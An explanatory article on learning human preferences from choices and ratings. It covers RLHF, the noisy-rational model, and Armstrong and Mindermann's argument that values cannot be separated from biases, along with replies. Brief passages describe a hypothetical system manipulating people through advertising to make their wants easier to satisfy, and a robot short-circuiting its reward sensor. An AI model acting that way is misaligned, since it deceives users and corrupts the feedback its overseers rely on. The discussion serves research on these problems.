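# Separating biases from values when learning preferences from human judgments

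## How machines learn preferences from choices and ratings

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, ratings and behavior. Developers use it when they cannot write a goal as a formula, as is usually the case with a chatbot or a household robot. The main difficulty is that people's choices and ratings do not always match what they value. The system has to assume something about how people's judgments differ from their values, and that assumption affects what it learns.

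Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people how desirable various whole lives were. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with some additional, mildly pleasant years. If good years add up, the longer life should rate higher, since it has everything the shorter one has and a little more. A system that learns from these ratings could infer that people value the average quality of a life, which the mild years lower. It could also infer that people value the total but misjudge it, perhaps because they pay little attention to how long a life lasts. Both explanations predict the same ratings, but they have opposite implications for whether the extra years are worth having.

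### Reward function, planner and policy

A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions, and researchers use it to represent what a person values. A *policy* is what the person does or says in every situation under consideration. The *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) include in the planner everything about how a person reasons, including skill, forgetfulness, short-sightedness and biases. They write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it.

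The life ratings can be decomposed in at least two ways. One pairs a reward function that scores a life by its average year with a planner that accurately reproduces the score. The other pairs a reward function that scores a life by its total with a planner that fails to account for length. Both produce the same ratings, so an observer who sees only the ratings cannot tell which decomposition is correct.

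An *error model* is an assumption about how a person's choices or ratings depart from what they value. It is in effect a description of the planner that the designer supplies in advance. Designers cannot avoid using one, because even treating every rating as correct relies on a very strict error model, which assumes that people make no errors.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system finds a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most basic version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. The learner knows the environment's possible states, the available actions and the chance that each action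 leads from one state to another. It also sees the policy of an agent that acts optimally there, and looks for a reward function that would make this policy optimal.

Every observed choice rules something out. If the agent takes one action in a state where others were open to it, the long-run reward of that action must be at least as high as the long-run reward of the alternatives. For a policy π this comes to a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action a:

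(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under the action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Every reward function that satisfies the inequalities explains the behaviour equally well. This version assumes that the agent makes no errors. Later methods relaxed this assumption by letting the agent act partly at random, with better actions more likely than worse ones.

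### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate themselves. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) therefore learns the reward function from people's comparisons or ratings of a system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks. Its agent acts in a video game or a robot simulator. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and marks which is better, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. A second network learns a reward function that predicts these judgments, and the agent trains to maximise that reward while the person continues to compare new clips. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

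Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that until then had only learned to continue text. Their version has three steps:

1. Human labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. Labellers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which answer a labeller would prefer.
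3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. When several people judge the same answers, developers also need a rule for combining their judgments, such as majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

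RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to refine a model after its initial training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers use RLHF to teach style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. They also still collect human comparisons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company pays crowd workers to do.

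### The noisy-rational choice model

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set out for RLHF, is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. This is the *noisy-rational choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality. For pairwise comparisons it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

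The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the option with the higher score. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to picking the better option every time. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. With β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of logistic(1), or about 0.73, so about 27 people in 100 should pick B by mistake. With β = 3, only about 5 should. Mistakes also become rarer as the gap between the scores grows. If β stays at 1 but A's score rises to 5, only about 2 people in 100 should pick B.

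Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The predicted error rate therefore approaches 5%, instead of zero, when one option is far better than the other.

The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all of them shared one reward function and every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean each labeller picked the higher-scoring answer about 84% of the time and made a mistake the rest of the time. Two labellers who wanted different things from a chatbot could agree at the same rate, and a single reward model with a single β would still treat their difference as noise.

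All of these errors are random. Whenever r(A) is above r(B) and β is positive, the formula puts the chance of choosing A above one half, so it cannot represent a case where most people prefer the worse of two options. If most raters prefer B, the learner can fit the data only by giving B the higher score.

Horter and colleagues illustrate systematic error with the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 80% of raters prefer a chatbot's wrong answer to this question over its right one, a learner with β = 1 fits their choices by scoring the wrong answer higher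 by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Assuming that the raters are less reliable does not correct the error. With β = 0.1, the same data imply a gap of 13.9, still in favour of the wrong answer. Adding ten thousand raters with the same habit would only increase the learner's confidence in this ranking.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the noisy-rational model assumes people estimate the worth of every option perfectly. In the model, errors occur only afterwards, when people choose. People who get the Linda problem wrong err earlier, in the estimate itself, and the same may be true of people who rate the shorter life higher. Probability theory establishes that the Linda answer is a mistake, but no comparable rule establishes how the years of a life combine to determine its worth.

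### Which ambiguities more data can remove

Researchers have known since the first work on inverse reinforcement learning that the same behaviour fits more than one reward function. Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds.

*Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, changes no optimal decision in any environment. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also put in this category the trivial reward function that scores everything the same, since it is compatible with any behaviour. The comparison formula has the same ambiguity, because it uses only differences in score, and doubling every score while halving β leaves each probability unchanged. Developers deal with this by convention.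 Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The choice of convention doesn't matter, because the order of the options stays the same.

*Experimental* ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments. A commuter who walks past a bakery every morning may like the bakery or may be taking the shortest way to the station. If the street were closed, the two explanations would make different predictions. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can freely set where each action leads needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function, up to the choice of units. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

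Without that assumption, a further ambiguity appears, and it is the one at issue in the life ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that knows a person's policy perfectly and can therefore predict everything the person will do. They prove that even this learner cannot determine the person's planner and reward function from the policy alone, because different pairs can produce the same policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for one simple kind of bias. A user with that bias acts the same way as an unbiased user in a different environment, however long the learner observes.

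In statistics, a reward function is *identifiable* if the data determine it uniquely. Here they do not, because different decompositions predict exactly the same observations. To choose between them, a designer has to add a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as a value or an error, which observations cannot supply. Unlike the ambiguity about dollars and cents, this one matters, because the two readings of the life ratings rank the lives in opposite orders.

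### Combining good and bad

The same question comes up with any regular habit in how people combine goods and bads. *Averaging* means judging a whole by the mean quality of its parts, so including another mildly good part can lower the judgment. *Adding* means judging a whole by the sum of its parts, so any good part raises the judgment. *Negativity weighting* means counting a bad more heavily than a good of equal size.

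Each habit could belong to the reward function or to the planner. Someone who turns down a holiday with one delightful day and one equally dreadful day may care more about avoiding dreadful days than about having delightful ones. Or they may care about both equally but give the dreadful day too much weight when deciding.

A system that only predicts ratings does not need to know whether a rating reflects a value or a bias. The distinction matters when the system acts on what it has learned. Developers want a reward function largely for cases where copying human behaviour is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that must outperform people or work in new environments. Such a system searches for the outcomes with the highest score, which can easily be ones that no one has rated. When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the start of training, the learned reward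 captured just part of the real one. In the table-tennis game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Ouyang and colleagues guard against this kind of failure with a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version trained by imitation. The penalty limits how much a wrong reward can change the model, but it does not correct the reward.

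Predicting what people would say about each new case does not solve the problem either, because an accurate prediction repeats any mistake in the original ratings. For example, a health programme might give many people with excellent lives a few more years, all of them mildly pleasant. A system advising on the programme would count it as a harm to everyone it reaches if the reward function scored each life by its average pleasantness, but as a benefit to all of them if the function used total pleasantness.

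## The view that behaviour alone cannot tell values from errors

Observing more behaviour may not settle whether people value a life's average year or misjudge its total. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour is not enough to separate values from errors either. They give short proofs for part of their argument, and the rest is a conjecture that they support with examples from psychology.

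### An observer who can predict every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, which is more information than any real system has. The observer tries to decompose π into a pair (p, R). They call a pair *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. In their version, R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state, and π names one action for each state.

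A state can include everything that has happened so far, so a model that assigns a person one fixed action per state still allows their choices to depend on the past.

Anna, an invented person, has a drink every morning and every night and always picks tea over coffee. Her tea keeps her awake, while the coffee on offer at night is decaffeinated. A friend might decompose her policy by saying that tea is better for her in the morning, coffee is better at night, and she drinks tea at night out of habit. This is only one possible decomposition, because the observer knows what Anna drinks and how each drink affects her sleep, but not how much she minds lying awake.

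### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π for any R. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy.

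Suppose Anna chooses tea even though she loves coffee and hates tea. This reward function is compatible with her behaviour if her planner leads her to tea regardless of her tastes. The observer can rule out some planners, such as one that always leads to coffee, and some combinations of planner and reward function, such as flawless decisions with a love of coffee. But Anna's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

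A statistician might reply that some reward functions still make her behaviour more probable than others. To calculate that probability, the observer has to add up over all the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term, P(p), is the probability that the observer gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it the sum is undefined. Suppose there are only two possible planners, one that picks the drink Anna likes better and one that picks the drink she likes less, and that the observer at first thinks her equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. If the observer gives the first planner a probability of 90%, her choice of tea implies a 90% chance that she prefers tea. If the observer gives that planner 10%, the same choice implies a 90% chance that she prefers coffee. At 50%, the observer learns nothing about her preference from the choice. The noisy-rational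 choice model avoids the problem by giving one planner a probability of 100%.

This ambiguity is more serious than the one that remains when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the milder kind. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, we can add to every reward the value of Φ in the current state minus its expected, discounted value in the next. When the rewards are summed over time, the added terms cancel except for the value of Φ at the start, which the person cannot change. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour which Φ, if any, is part of the reward. A system that picks the wrong Φ will still recommend the same actions in that environment, but if the planner is also unknown, it may recommend the opposite actions.

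Biechy and colleagues prove their related result for an observer who sees a user's choices but not how well those choices turn out. For example, a user might choose repeatedly between two services, one good 80% of the time and the other 40%, but notice only half of the good experiences. This user makes the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user whose services are good 40% and 20% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them. This observer could learn more by testing the services. Testing would not help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, because the observer there already knows everything about the environment.

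### What acting on a wrong guess can cost

A system that acts for Anna has to use some reward function, and *regret* measures what it loses by using the wrong one. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn and what the chosen policy earns, with both scored by the true reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a robot that receives its rewards through a faulty sensor. In one example, the robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot could distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes might be the false one. If any fault is possible, the readings can't help the robot choose.

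The proof matches each possible world with a mirror world in which every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r. A suitable fault in the sensor makes the readings in the two worlds identical, so the robot behaves the same way in both. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy would earn 90 in the first world and the worst would earn 10. In the mirror world the best policy also earns 90, because it is the one that earned 10 before. A robot that earns x in the first world earns 100 − x in the mirror world. Its regret is 90 − x in one and x − 10 in the other, which always add up to 80. At least one of them must therefore be 40 or more, which is half of the largest possible regret. In general, for any policy π,

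max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to preference learning by replacing the unknown fault with an unknown planner. Like the fault, the planner comes between the true reward and what the learner observes. A reviewer of their paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference saw little new in this step and thought their main contribution was the later result about simplicity.

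Suppose a machine serves Anna one drink, and either tea is worth 1 to her and coffee −1, or the reverse. If the machine serves tea and she prefers coffee, the regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 in both cases. Any other odds raise the expected regret in one of the cases, so the machine cannot guarantee less than half of the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar theorem with an agent that moves between two states and has no information about which one carries the reward. The best it can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value.

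The bound describes the worst case but does not estimate how likely that case is. It is probably fine for a machine to serve Anna tea in the morning, but the evidence for "probably" comes from a belief that people mostly choose what they like, not from her behaviour. Anyone who holds this belief has already assigned probabilities to planners.

### Five explanations of one tea drinker

Armstrong and Mindermann construct simple but useless explanations, which they call *degenerate*. Each can be built from the policy alone. A preference for simple explanations would therefore not exclude them, even if it removed the bizarre planners that Theorem 1 allows.

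The first is the *indifferent planner*, p_π, paired with a reward of zero. This planner returns π for every reward function, as in the proof of Theorem 1. In this case, Anna picks tea even though nothing matters to her.

The second pairs the *greedy planner*, p_g, with a reward function, R_π. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. On this reading, Anna picks tea because she always wants tea, even on nights when it keeps her awake.

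The third reverses both parts of the second. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest reward. The reward function −R_π gives −1 to whatever the person does. On this reading, Anna dislikes tea and picks it because she always does what she likes least.

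The same reversal works on any explanation, including a sensible one. In the friend's account of Anna, (p, R), she picks the better drink in the morning and has the same again at night. Since −p(−R) = p(R), the pair (−p, −R) also predicts tea every time. The table shows what each explanation implies for a machine that serves Anna what is best for her.

| Explanation | How Anna chooses | Morning reward (tea / coffee) | Night reward (tea / coffee) | Best drinks for her |
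|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the friend's account | The better drink in the morning, the same again at night | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Tea, then coffee |
| (p_π, 0) | Tea, whatever she likes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | No difference |
| (p_g, R_π) | The drink with the higher reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Tea both times |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | The drink with the lower reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Coffee both times |
| (−p, −R) | The worse drink in the morning, the same again at night | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Coffee, then tea |

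All five pairs predict Anna's behaviour perfectly, but between them they recommend every possible combination of drinks, as well as no preference. The greedy pair looks harmless in the morning, when most people would agree that Anna wants tea, but it goes wrong at night because it treats everything she does as correct. None of the three degenerate pairs separates her good choices from her bad ones, because in the first two she never makes a mistake and in the third she makes the same mistake every time.

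The ambiguity matters even more when the system can change how people behave. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that can press two buttons. It presses the first until an outsider flips a switch, then presses the second until the outsider flips the switch back. The agent may value the first button, and the switch forces it to press the second, as coercive brain surgery might. It may have valued the second all along, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. All three explanations are compatible with everything the agent does in every situation.

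Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about advertising. A system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. If the system assigns even a small probability to manipulation creating genuine new wants, it may gain by manipulating people. This happens when the new wants are far easier to satisfy than the old ones and satisfying them does little harm by the old standard.

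### How to measure simplicity

Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal, often helps learners get around results like Theorem 1. "No free lunch" theorems show that every learning method performs equally badly when averaged over all possible data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that this average includes vast numbers of worlds with no pattern. In practice, learners assume that the world has regularities, and this assumption generally works.

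Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Before any observation, a *simplicity prior* assigns higher probability to explanations with shorter programs. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the probability.

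The length of a program depends on the programming language. A well-known theorem shows that switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the friend's account of Anna is the one-character program "0" and every other explanation needs a very long program. Anyone who applied Occam's razor using that language would choose the friend's account.

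Researchers have looked for a natural language that would rule out such tricks but have not yet found one. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to define one by averaging over all universal computers, giving more weight to those that the others can easily simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the average he needed does not exist.

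The choice of language matters less for ordinary prediction. A learner that uses a simplicity prior to predict a computable sequence of zeros and ones makes only a limited number of mistakes, whichever language it uses, because new data rule out bad hypotheses. But the explanations of Anna's behaviour all predict the same data, so no observation can correct a poor choice of language.

### Why the simplest explanations include degenerate ones

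Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations. These are applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into the indifferent planner or into the reward for following that policy, attaching a zero reward or the greedy planner, and reversing the signs of a planner-reward pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never adds more than c bits. Most programming languages need little code for these operations. The greedy planner, for example, only needs a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far.

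Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. For the indifferent planner, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with Anna's policy, and let its shortest program be K bits long.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The result is Anna's policy, because the pair is compatible.
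3. Add instructions to turn this policy into the indifferent planner and to attach a reward of zero.
4. The language is c-reasonable, so the indifferent pair has a program of at most K + c bits.
5. No compatible pair has a program shorter than K bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum.

The proofs for the other two differ only in the third step. If the simplest explanation of a person took a million bits and c were 500, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,500 bits.

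Proposition 8 covers the reversed pair, (−p, −R). Reversing the signs of (p, R) adds at most c bits of complexity, and reversing them again to restore the original pair also adds at most c bits. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most c, so complexity cannot reliably separate a sensible account of what someone values from one that reverses all of it.

Both propositions show that certain explanations are close in complexity, but not that they are equally complex. A difference of 20 bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about a million, so a strict simplicity prior could still strongly favour one pair over another. The propositions do not determine which pair it would favour, and changing the language could change the order. They also rely on intuition for the size of c. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also complained that an early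 draft put no upper limit on a similar constant, and noted that a large constant makes the result less impressive.

Armstrong and Mindermann check several other measures of simplicity in an appendix. One of them counts running time as well as length. The greedy planner would be slow if it compared every action, because it would have to run the policy once for each. But if it can read the reward function's code, it can recognise the form "1 for whatever the policy does" and run the policy only once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. However, one could then explain Anna's mornings with the indifferent pair and her nights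 with the greedy one, and divide up the states until the combined planner and reward function were about equally complex.

Developers of neural networks usually encourage simplicity through *regularisation*, which penalises complicated solutions during training. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's informal version, the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation. The editor still takes the argument as a sign that regularisation would also be insufficient.

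### The conjecture that sensible explanations are complex

Theorem 1, the regret bound and Propositions 7 and 8 all have proofs, although the two propositions depend on the choice of language. None of them rules out that the sensible explanation is as simple as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They offer no proof, and Daniel Kokotajlo has disputed this step in a reply. A proof would need an exact definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would probably also solve the original problem.

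Their first argument is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. Their example is *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later judgment towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might decide a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth.

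A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this bias is for every product and every person. Armstrong and Mindermann ask, for instance, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correlation between digits and offers was 0.419 for the chocolates and 0.328 for each of the two wines, but with 55 students that gap could easily be chance. Which product shows more bias also depends on the measure. Students with the highest digits offered about 3.2 times as much for wine as those with the lowest, but only about 2.2 times as much for chocolates.

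Later research makes the size of the anchoring effect less certain. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* reports very weak effects when researchers repeated the procedure with ordinary goods, and none for simple lotteries. Maniadis, in *2001 anchoring in economics*, describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. The effect was larger outside the laboratory and smaller when people were selling instead of buying. If anchoring is often weak, it is a less striking example of irrationality, but because it changes with the setting, it also takes more information to describe.

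But a complicated bias does not by itself establish the conjecture. The policy already specifies what each student would offer after seeing each number, so every compatible pair, including the degenerate ones, must contain that information. The reasonable pair must also specify which offers are mistakes. The greedy pair implies that the keyboard really is worth $56 to one student and $16 to another. Someone who calls that difference a bias has to say what the keyboard is worth to each of them.

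In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much money they would need to sit through an unpleasant noise. The average was 59.60 cents among people who had first considered a price of 50 cents, 39.82 cents among those who had considered 10 cents, and 43.87 cents among those who had seen no price. Treating the last figure as the true one assumes that people reveal what they value when they have seen no price, and the figures do not support that assumption over the alternatives.

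The second argument is that people judge the rationality of the same behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways and traced this to different cultural ideas of the person. People within one culture can also disagree, as Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 with a well-known puzzle about gambles. Even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about the person who drew it up, including their culture and how the issue was presented to them. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann do not think a system could simply ask people which of their choices were irrational.

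The complexity this adds depends on the number of separate disagreements. Recording the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit. If reasonable people differed on only ten such questions, settling all of them would add about ten bits, too few to place the reasonable pair far from the minimum. The conjecture requires many disagreements that are hard to derive from one another. The examples make this plausible but don't establish how many such disagreements there are.

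Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point to past failures. Economists have inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. That assumption is often a fair approximation, but failing at something does not show that a person wanted to fail. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree, but no one has specified the procedure precisely enough to settle disputes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these failures indicative but do not claim they are proof. The inference is weak because a short program can be very hard to find.

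The reviewer who criticised the undefined constant also objected that the draft assumed the complexity of the reasonable pair without justifying it. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. Another reviewer, less impressed, wrote that researchers already knew that rewards are ambiguous and that existing methods still perform well enough. Those methods do perform well enough on many tasks with clear goals, where people make few systematic mistakes. This is less reassuring when the ratings themselves may be wrong, as when people rated lives lower for having extra pleasant years.

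### Hume's gap and shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of an older problem. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* summarises his point as saying that no one can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner has to connect them.

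In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies the same idea to RLHF. A rater who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep moral commitment or a passing whim, may have misunderstood the question, or may be trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri adds that a designer who assumes people have a utility function, and uses data only to estimate it, does not close the gap, because that assumption is itself a normative commitment.

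The comparison with Hume depends on what the reward function R represents. If R represents what Anna ought to drink, no description of her can determine it without a premise about what is good for her. If R represents what she cares about, it is arguably a psychological fact, and her choices are merely poor evidence of it. Theorem 1 holds either way, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy.

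The result also seems too strong, because people routinely work out what others want and where they have made mistakes. Anna's friend did so over a cup of tea, and other friends would probably agree with that friend. Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that a machine would need these assumptions too. They hope a small set would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

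Researchers now often start from this conclusion. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite the result and train their system on examples of behaviour whose true rewards are already known, so that it can learn how behaviour relates to reward. This works when someone can supply the true rewards, as in a robotics task with a fixed target. To supply them for the value of a life, someone would first have to decide whether the mild years count in its favour.

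It is unclear how many assumptions a system would need. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a commenter argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, gives good evidence against reward functions that reverse human values. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the intended one. In Anna's case, assuming that people usually choose what is good for them removes the two explanations with reversed signs, and assuming that she cares about something removes the indifferent one. Tea in the morning is best under both remaining explanations. To choose between them, the machine needs a further assumption about whether a night's sleep matters more to her than a cup of tea.

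## The view that simplicity, access to the mind or active tests can find the division

Several people who replied to Armstrong and Mindermann accept that behaviour fits many explanations, and look for another way to identify the right one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thinks Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments do not rule out simplicity as a guide. Others propose looking inside the brain, or changing what people experience and watching how they respond.

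### Whether the sensible explanation is the simplest

Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but suggests that the sensible pair could still be the simplest way to generate a person's policy. He calls this possibility the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is 10,000 bits long, and that it computes what she likes and how she decides, then applies the second to the first. The indifferent pair also has to contain her policy, so it needs the same 10,000 bits plus a few more, perhaps 20, to turn the policy into a planner. A strict simplicity prior would then strongly favour the sensible pair.

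The argument then depends on the conjecture that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum, and Kokotajlo finds the arguments for this conjecture weak. Human irrationality may take a lot of information to describe, but so does the behaviour that every pair has to reproduce. The sensible pair contains more information than the policy, but so does any particular method of generating the policy, since many methods would give the same result. The long failure to find a simple account of human rationality is weak evidence that none exists, since physicists have not finished their work either.

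Armstrong replied in the comments by comparing the pairs to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first. Here the first picture is the policy, and the second is a list of which choices are errors and how serious each one is. The sensible pair has a long and varied list, while the degenerate pairs have trivial ones, in which either no choice is an error or every choice is equally bad.

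Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the conclusion. If the shortest program for the policy already generates it from the sensible pair, listing the errors adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but only if there is a simple way to get from behaviour to errors, and nobody has found one. He was not very worried about the three degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs that are almost as bad would take their place, and a designer who excluded all of those would in effect have defined the sensible pair by hand.

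Neither side has proved its case. The hypothesis is more plausible if brains produce choices by pursuing something like a reward function, though one commenter would be "astonished" if brains worked this way.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argues that the same reasoning would defeat the search for laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws, L, to initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. This equation has degenerate solutions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law under which E then happens. Or the initial conditions could already contain all of E, with laws that do nothing. Both solutions can reuse the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics.

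Some commenters thought the cases differ because physicists only want to predict E, which any of these pairs will do, while a machine that serves Anna needs the reward function itself. Kokotajlo pointed out that scientists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether anything would have changed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. The law that E simply happens implies that nothing would have changed, because it produces E from any starting point.

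Another commenter gave a better reason to separate the two cases. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of examples of how they act on different inputs. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, but an observer of Anna sees only one policy and no reward functions. To learn her planner as physicists learn laws, the observer would have to see what the same planner does with other, known reward functions.

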